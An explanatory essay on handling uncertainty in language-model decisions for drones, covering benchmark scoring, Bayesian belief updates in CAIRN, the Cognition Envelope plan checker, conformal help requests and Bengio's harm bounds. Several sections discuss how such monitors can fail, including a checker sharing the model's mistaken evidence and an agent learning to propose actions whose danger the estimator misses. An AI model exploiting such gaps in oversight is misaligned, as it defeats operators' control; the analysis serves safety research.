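A drone needs to recognize when it doesn't know enough to choose, so that it can look again or ask its operator. Samanta and colleagues cite Kalai and others (2025), who argue that guessing becomes the best strategy when tests reward confident guesses over admitted uncertainty.

UAVBench's scoring rewards guessing because it counts a reply that names no option as wrong. Always answering C scores 25.30%, while declining every question would score 0. If each wrong answer lost a point and declining scored 0, always answering C would score about −49 per 100 questions.

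Michelson and colleagues plan to measure how well decision models abstain when uncertain. An operator who lets a model choose "look again" has to test whether it does so when the evidence is poor.

### What the drone's posterior relies on

Bayes' rule is easy for the survey drone to apply, but the result is useful only if the drone has a list of possible states, measured error rates for its sensors, a correct account of which readings are independent, and a record of outcomes to check its probabilities against. A language model's probability may be a number the model writes or the probability it assigns internally to a token such as "A" or "hazard".

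A structured decision model has a fixed list of hazards, but an engineer has to write it, and anything left off gets no probability. In UAVBench the correct answer is always on the list, but on a real flight it may be missing. A language model that writes freely can name a hazard that nobody listed, which is an advantage over a Bayesian network, but its stated probabilities may cover a different set of hazards each time. In a guessing game about animals, Filbry and colleagues handled this by keeping a shortlist that changed every round, which departs from strict Bayesian updating. Token probabilities are spread over all possible text, so Gupta and colleagues had to pick out the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" and rescale them.

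Neither form includes a measured likelihood unless someone supplies one. An alarm from the example detector implies a hazard probability of 0.15, while an alarm from the detector that Li and colleagues measured implies 0.96, yet the words "the detector raised an alarm" describe both. Without the error rates, the model has only what it learned about detectors in general from its training text. With them, a reasoning model can state the right posterior. A token probability is less dependable here, as with the small models that ignored a coin's stated bias.

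Most of these tests provide little information about how language models handle dependent observations. Coin flips are independent by design, and the update rule that Filbry and colleagues use assumes that results are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. If the prompt describes the camera's position, a language model might recognize that two frames of the same rock are nearly the same evidence, but it would still need a measured correlation to determine how much to discount the second. Asking the model twice raises the same problem. LFM2 repeated its answers exactly on the questions that Michelson and colleagues reran, so the second answer added no evidence.

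Checking whether a model's confidence is calibrated to real flights requires flight outcomes, but UAVBench has only an answer key. A model that matched the key 90% of the time when it reported 0.9 would be calibrated to the key, but it may not be calibrated to real flights. Michelson and colleagues haven't yet measured calibration and warn against reading the option probabilities as true confidence. Training can also worsen calibration. Samanta and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training and much less so after the later stages.

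An operator can build the missing track record by logging a model's probabilities and the outcomes, as for any other forecaster. It takes about 300 flights without a failure to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate below 1%. A new model version or a different onboard computer can change the probabilities, so the operator would have to show that the old record still applies or start a new one.

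## Bayesian checks on a language model's decisions

A language model's answers can be useful even when its stated probabilities are unreliable. A drone's software can treat an answer as a sensor reading with a measured error rate. It can also use a separate probabilistic model to evaluate an action proposed by the language model before the drone carries it out.

*Handling Uncertainty in UAV Sensor Information using Bayesian Belief Network* (2025) applies the first approach to forest fire detection. Onboard sensors detect an object's color and shape, a language model interprets the drone's image, and each source becomes a node in a Bayesian network whose probability tables draw on expert judgment. The team tested this in a laboratory with a small DJI Ryze Tello drone and objects that do not burn. The test showed that the parts work together, but it did not measure how accurately the network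 would identify real fires.

If 1 scene in 100 contains a fire and the model has the same error rates as the hazard detector, a report of fire raises the probability of a fire to 0.15, just as one alarm did for a hazard. "Certainly a fire" and "probably a fire" raise it by the same amount unless someone has measured separate error rates for them.

If a color sensor that responds to 80% of fires and 10% of other scenes also responds, the probability of fire rises to 0.59. This figure holds only if the sensor's errors are independent of the model's, and they may not be, since an orange tarpaulin could cause a false alarm in both.

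A language model can also help build the network. *BIRD* starts from the finding that language models estimated probabilities poorly but could list the factors that might affect them. It arranges those factors in a Bayesian network and uses the network to compute the probability. This was more accurate than asking the model for a number.

### CAIRN: beliefs about where to search

CAIRN, a program for groups of search-and-rescue drones, gives the language model a larger role. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes how CAIRN chooses among five strategies: searching trails, shelters, waterways, contours or the region around the last known point. At the start, a Bayesian network combines the weather, terrain and lost person's profile, and Bayes' rule gives each strategy a probability.

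CAIRN uses a different rule once the drones find clues. GPT-4o rates a clue's relevance, works out what it implies and names the strategy it supports. The program then multiplies the belief in that strategy by 1 + γ and rescales all five beliefs so that they add up to one. The factor γ comes from three ratings:

γ = 0.5 × relevance + 0.25 × confidence in recognizing the object + 0.25 × confidence in the interpretation

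The program converts a rating of High to 0.8, Medium to 0.4 and Low to 0.1. The weights come from the team's worked example.

In another of the team's examples, the region search has a probability of 0.65 and the waterways search 0.12. If a drone finds the missing girl's red hat in a lake and all three ratings are High, γ is 0.8. The probability of the waterways search rises to 0.20 and that of the region search falls to 0.59.

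Bayes' rule also multiplies beliefs and rescales them, but its multiplier is a ratio of likelihoods. Here that would be how many times more probable a hat in the lake is if the waterways search is the right one than if it isn't. CAIRN never estimates this ratio. If it were 20, the belief should rise to 0.73. At a beach where children lose red hats all summer, the ratio might be close to 1, and the belief should hardly move. The ratings produce a belief of 0.20 in both cases unless the language model outputs different words for them.

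These values also keep the multiplier between 1.1 and 1.8, so no single clue can be decisive. A clue rated Low throughout still raises the odds of its strategy by 10% unless the operator rejects it, and seven such clues outweigh one rated High. From the starting beliefs above, three High clues would put the waterways search ahead, even if they were three photographs of the same hat that the software counted separately.

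The rule for failed searches is closer to Bayes' rule. Once the drones have covered a share β of a strategy's area without finding the person, CAIRN can multiply the belief in that strategy by 1 − β. This is the correct likelihood if the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the area and the cameras never miss. If the cameras detect only 80% of people, the multiplier after 60% coverage should be 0.52 instead of 0.4. CAIRN also waits for a minimum coverage, such as 60%, before it lowers the belief.

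These beliefs determine how freely the drones can act. If one strategy dominates, a drone may work within it or switch to it, but any other switch needs an operator's approval. If the beliefs are spread evenly, a drone may switch among the leading strategies and only has to notify the operator. Further guardrails compare an action's drawbacks with its benefits, use other language model agents to check for safety, ethical and legal problems, and enforce fixed limits on altitude, range and battery reserve.

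In a simulated search for a lost girl, a red hat found by a lake raised the belief in the waterways search strategy, but not enough for the drones to switch to it on their own. An operator approved the switch, and a drone found the girl on the shore. Cleland-Huang and colleagues set the probabilities and factors by their own judgment and report that the simulations behaved as expected. They have not yet compared CAIRN with an ordinary grid search to measure its benefit.

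### The Cognition Envelope: a map that checks plans

Many of the same researchers then built a check that is separate from the language model. In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) worry that a model reviewing its own reasoning can repeat its mistakes. In their system, GPT-4o describes a clue, rates its relevance, proposes areas to search and decides whether to send the plan to a drone or an operator. The check, called a cognition envelope, examines only the proposed areas. One part checks how much time and power searching them would take, and the other compares them with a probability map like those that search planners use.

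The map multiplies two quantities for each grid cell:

- **Reachability** is high if the person could have walked there from the last known point in the time available, and falls off smoothly beyond that. The walking time allows for terrain, slope, water and the person's age and fitness.
- **Affinity** is high near features that attract lost people or guide their movement, such as trails, roads and shorelines. The program models 11 types of feature.

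It adds up the result over each search area, divides by the number of unsearched cells, and rescales the areas' scores to sum to one. Three signals then determine what happens to a plan. The rank runs from 1 for the best area to 0 for the worst. The ratio is the area's score divided by the best area's score. The entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread, from 0 when one area has the entire score to 1 when all areas are equal.

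The envelope accepts a plan if both its rank and its ratio reach the acceptance thresholds. If not, it alerts an operator when either one reaches a lower alert threshold, and rejects the plan when neither does. All the thresholds loosen linearly as entropy rises.

Suppose that as entropy rises from zero to full, the acceptance thresholds fall from 0.9 to 0.5 for rank and from 0.8 to 0.4 for ratio, while the alert thresholds fall from 0.6 to 0.3 for rank and from 0.5 to 0.2 for ratio. The five areas in the table have an entropy of 0.82, so a plan needs a rank of 0.57 and a ratio of 0.47 for acceptance, and a rank of 0.35 or a ratio of 0.25 for an alert.

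| Area | Reachability | Affinity | Score | Rank | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| Lakeshore | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.58 | accept |
| Forest edge | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.38 | alert |
| Meadow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.13 | reject |
| Far riverbank | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 | reject |

The team tested the envelope on ten search scenarios, five of them based on real incidents. Each scenario had seven variants, such as a blurred clue, an irrelevant clue or different weather, and five elapsed times from 10 to 90 minutes. Two of the seven variants placed the clue far from the last known point. The paper counts 350 tests when it describes the design and 360 when it gives these results:

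| Clue location | Accepted | Sent to operator | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures are based on a map that did not take the clue into account. When the team updated the map beforehand to reflect the clue's location, the envelope accepted more plans in both groups.

The acceptance rates do not show that the accepted plans were right, because the scenarios specify a clue but not where the missing person is. The remote plans followed clues that the language model had judged relevant, often correctly, so rejecting one might have stopped a pointless flight or ignored a real lead. A gate based only on distance from the last known point might produce similar acceptance rates. A better test would place a simulated person in each scenario and compare how often accepted and rejected plans found that person.

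### When the model's judgment updates the map

A second problem is that the envelope checks the language model's plan using a map that depends on the same model's judgment. The map is updated when the model rates a clue as at least moderately relevant.

Suppose the area around an old boot has a score of 0.02 and the best area has 0.20, so the envelope would reject a plan to search near the boot. If the model wrongly attributes the boot to the missing hiker, the update might multiply the nearby score by 20. The area would then have the highest score on the map, and the envelope would accept a plan that the model proposed because of the same mistake.

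The effect on safety could be large. If the model made this mistake with 10% of irrelevant clues and the original map stopped 80% of the resulting plans, 2% of irrelevant clues would divert a drone. If the updated map stopped only 10% of those plans, 9% of irrelevant clues would. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that the envelope and the language model may share evidence, which introduces confirmation bias, and they suggest another monitor to judge how reliable the evidence is.

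Their tests give limited reassurance about the first step. The model recognized 47 of 50 relevant clues and correctly dismissed all ten irrelevant ones. Ten correct dismissals put the 95% upper bound on the false acceptance rate at 24%, by the formula for clean test flights. The irrelevant clues also seem easy to dismiss, such as a broken bicycle in a search for a small child. Models newer than GPT-4o may make fewer mistakes, but any mistake would still affect both the plan and the check.

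One remedy, suggested by the fire detection network, is to treat the relevance rating as a reading with an error rate. Suppose the model rates 94% of relevant items as relevant but also gives that rating to 10% of irrelevant ones. In remote country, where 30% of the items a drone finds might belong to the missing person, an item rated relevant has a 0.80 probability of being theirs. On a busy trail, where the share might be 2%, the probability is only 0.16. The map should then be a weighted average of the updated and original versions, with that probability as the weight on the updated one. The envelope already makes smaller adjustments for weaker evidence, but this weight would have to come from measured errors instead of the model's own rating.

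### Looser thresholds on a flat map

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues loosen the thresholds so that operators will review more plans when the map is uncertain. But when the map is nearly flat, the rule can lead operators to review fewer plans. All the areas have almost the same score, so every ratio is close to 1 and passes every test. Only the rank can then keep a plan from being accepted automatically, and the rank depends on tiny differences in score.

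With the strict thresholds from the example, the envelope would accept the top 10% of areas and send the other 90% to an operator. It would accept half and send the rest to an operator under the loose thresholds that apply at high entropy. It would reject nothing in either case, so loosening the thresholds only reduces human review. Similarly, CAIRN's drones need permission less often when no strategy dominates.

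This is reasonable if the person really could be anywhere, because the language model's choice is then as good as any other and the cost check still applies. It is dangerous if the map is flat because terrain data are missing or the last known point is wrong. Poor data then remove the grounds for an objection, as with diluted collision probabilities. The envelope could report separately that the map is too flat to judge a plan, and leave the decision to an operator.

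Another design reverses the order and calculates risk first. Nelson's *Dual-Perspective Risk Analysis for Human-LLM Decision Comparison in UAV Swarm Navigation* describes a student project on drones that have retreated from an area where their navigation fails. A program scores possible new positions by conditional value at risk, the average loss across a chosen worst fraction of cases. A person or a language model then picks a position, depending on which of six risk-based autonomy levels applies. The program scores each position twice, once with the true boundaries of the failure zones and once with only what the drones have discovered. The difference between the scores shows how much incomplete knowledge distorts the risk estimate. The results so far come from automated tests, and the comparison with human operators has not yet been done.

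### Robots that ask for help

A language model can also be kept in check by making it ask a person when several actions remain plausible. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, do this with conformal prediction, which sets the limit from past errors and needs no prior. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
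2. The model assigns a probability to each option's letter.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses.

The threshold comes from about 400 earlier situations in which people marked the correct action. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method sets the threshold at a level that the correct action reached in 341 of the 400. Ren and colleagues make the target slightly stricter so that the same examples can be used for many later tasks with 99% confidence.

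If the threshold were 0.2 and the survey drone's model gave "continue" 0.55, "look again" 0.25 and "divert" 0.12, the drone would ask its operator to choose between "continue" and "look again", because both scores are above the threshold. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the threshold compensates for a model that is usually too confident or too cautious.

Plans with several steps need a stricter threshold because a miss at any step can spoil the plan. KnowNo therefore scores each past task by the lowest probability the model assigned to the correct action at any step. It sets the threshold from those scores, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

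Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted toy food over several steps and handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Decisions with help | Correct plans without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% | 41% |
| Kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 62% |

A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities needed help with 72% and 81% of decisions to reach the same share of correct plans. The group also ran the kitchen planner without the robot and with GPT-3.5, which favored certain answer letters. The share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%, so a worse model takes more of the operator's time but doesn't make the plans less reliable.

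The kitchen robot chose correct plans 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution. It holds only if new situations resemble the calibration cases, the text describes everything relevant in the scene, and the person answers correctly. If a drone's detector misses a cable, the text will omit it, and if the drone loses its radio link, it can't ask a person for help.

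Frequent requests are a serious problem when one pilot supervises 20 drones. If each drone made one decision a minute and asked for help with 58% of them, the pilot would get about 12 requests a minute. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduce the number of requests by training the model with a penalty that applies whenever a wrong action passes the threshold along with the correct one.

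A small model, Gemma3-1B, moved a simulated robot around a grid with a target success rate of 95%. Before training, the model was so often confident and wrong that the robot had to ask for help at every step. Ordinary training on correct actions cut the help rate to 12.7%, and the new penalty cut it to 9.7%. The robot still completed only about half of its missions without asking for help.

Wang and colleagues also tried 80 missions with different objects and a different grid, keeping the old threshold. The success rate was 98.1% and the help rate 6%, which is encouraging, although the guarantee no longer applied. *INSIGHT* (2025), on robots that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, likewise tests help requests under familiar conditions, where the guarantee formally holds, and with new objects and positions, where it doesn't.

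*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes excessive requests to the model's poor probabilities, which let too many actions pass the threshold. It proposes a fix that draws on Bayesian models of human intent. The model lists what the person might have meant, assigns each possibility a probability, and uses these probabilities to adjust its confidence in the actions. The robot then asks less often, and its sets still contain the right action at a high rate.

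### Bounding the probability of harm

Unlike a request for help, which depends on which action is correct, a safety check depends on the probability that an action will cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take the highest harm probability among the theories of how the world works that remain plausible. Averaging over all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, can give far too low an estimate if the true theory currently looks unlikely.

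They rank the theories from most to least probable and call a theory plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times. When it does, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true harm probability. The data need not be independent, as long as the true theory describes how they depend on each other.

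Suppose the survey drone is at the mountain pass again, with the same three wind models and calm readings as before. The chance of losing it on the crossing is 0.02 in light wind, 0.1 in gusty wind and 0.6 in severe turbulence. To be 95% sure of keeping the true theory even if it is severe turbulence, which has a prior of 0.1, α has to be below 0.005. The table uses α = 0.004.

| Calm readings | Average harm | Theories in the set | Upper bound on harm |
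|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | all three | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.04 | all three | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.04 | light, gusty | 0.1 |
| 22 | 0.02 | light | 0.02 |

If the operator accepts a 5% risk, a drone that uses the average can cross after two calm readings, while one that uses the bound has to wait for 22. The extra readings protect the drone if it arrived during a lull in gusty or severe wind, but it may run out of battery while waiting.

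The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior above zero, so it doesn't cover a danger that no theory includes. A very small prior is almost as troublesome. If the true theory's prior might be one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005 for the same 95% assurance, and the set will keep nearly every theory that predicts disaster. A second, simpler bound uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. It requires independent data and holds only after enough observations, a number the theorem doesn't specify.

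Bengio and colleagues tested these checks on a simulated agent that chose among ten options with unknown rewards for up to 25 steps. A reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the run, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. Across 10,000 runs, a check with a small α blocked almost every action, preventing most explosions but also most rewards. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of α performed much like the simple average, so the guarantee brought no clear practical gain in this test.

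Even a check that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on the risk of an explosion was 10% per action. Taking 25 actions at that limit gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion, so a risk limit for the whole run would have to be divided among the actions, as in a drone's mission plan.

The calculation is also hard to do. The drone can check each of three theories of the wind, but a general theory of what an AI agent's actions might cause is too large to write down. Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks to estimate the posteriors and find the cautious theories, and they list the resulting errors as an open problem. The agent could learn to propose actions whose danger the estimator misses.

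### A predictor trained for honesty

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would estimate the probability that another AI's action would cause harm, and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. It would also reject questions with extremely improbable premises, because the resulting estimates can be meaningless.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. The training data separate facts from claims. If a report says that a pass is safe, the data record that "someone wrote that the pass is safe", and the predictor has to infer whether it is. The same separation would help the Cognition Envelope, which now updates its map based on the language model's claim that a clue is relevant. Training also never rewards a prediction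 for what happens after people act on it, which is meant to keep the predictor from steering events.

The guardrail compares the odds of harm from giving an answer with the odds of harm from withholding it, and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the odds too much. The same comparison would suit a drone, because doing nothing is rarely safe for it. If crossing the pass has a 4% risk of harm and turning back has a 3% risk, a fixed limit of 1% rules out both, but the odds of harm from crossing are only 1.35 times the odds from turning back.

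Bengio and colleagues also bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would repeatedly underestimate harm in a coordinated way. The chance is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but don't measure them for a working system.

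The safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, manipulated inputs or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also holds only relative to the posterior, which can be wrong. If the training data contain nothing about unmarked cables in mountain passes, an honest predictor could assign a low probability of harm to a flight that hits a cable.
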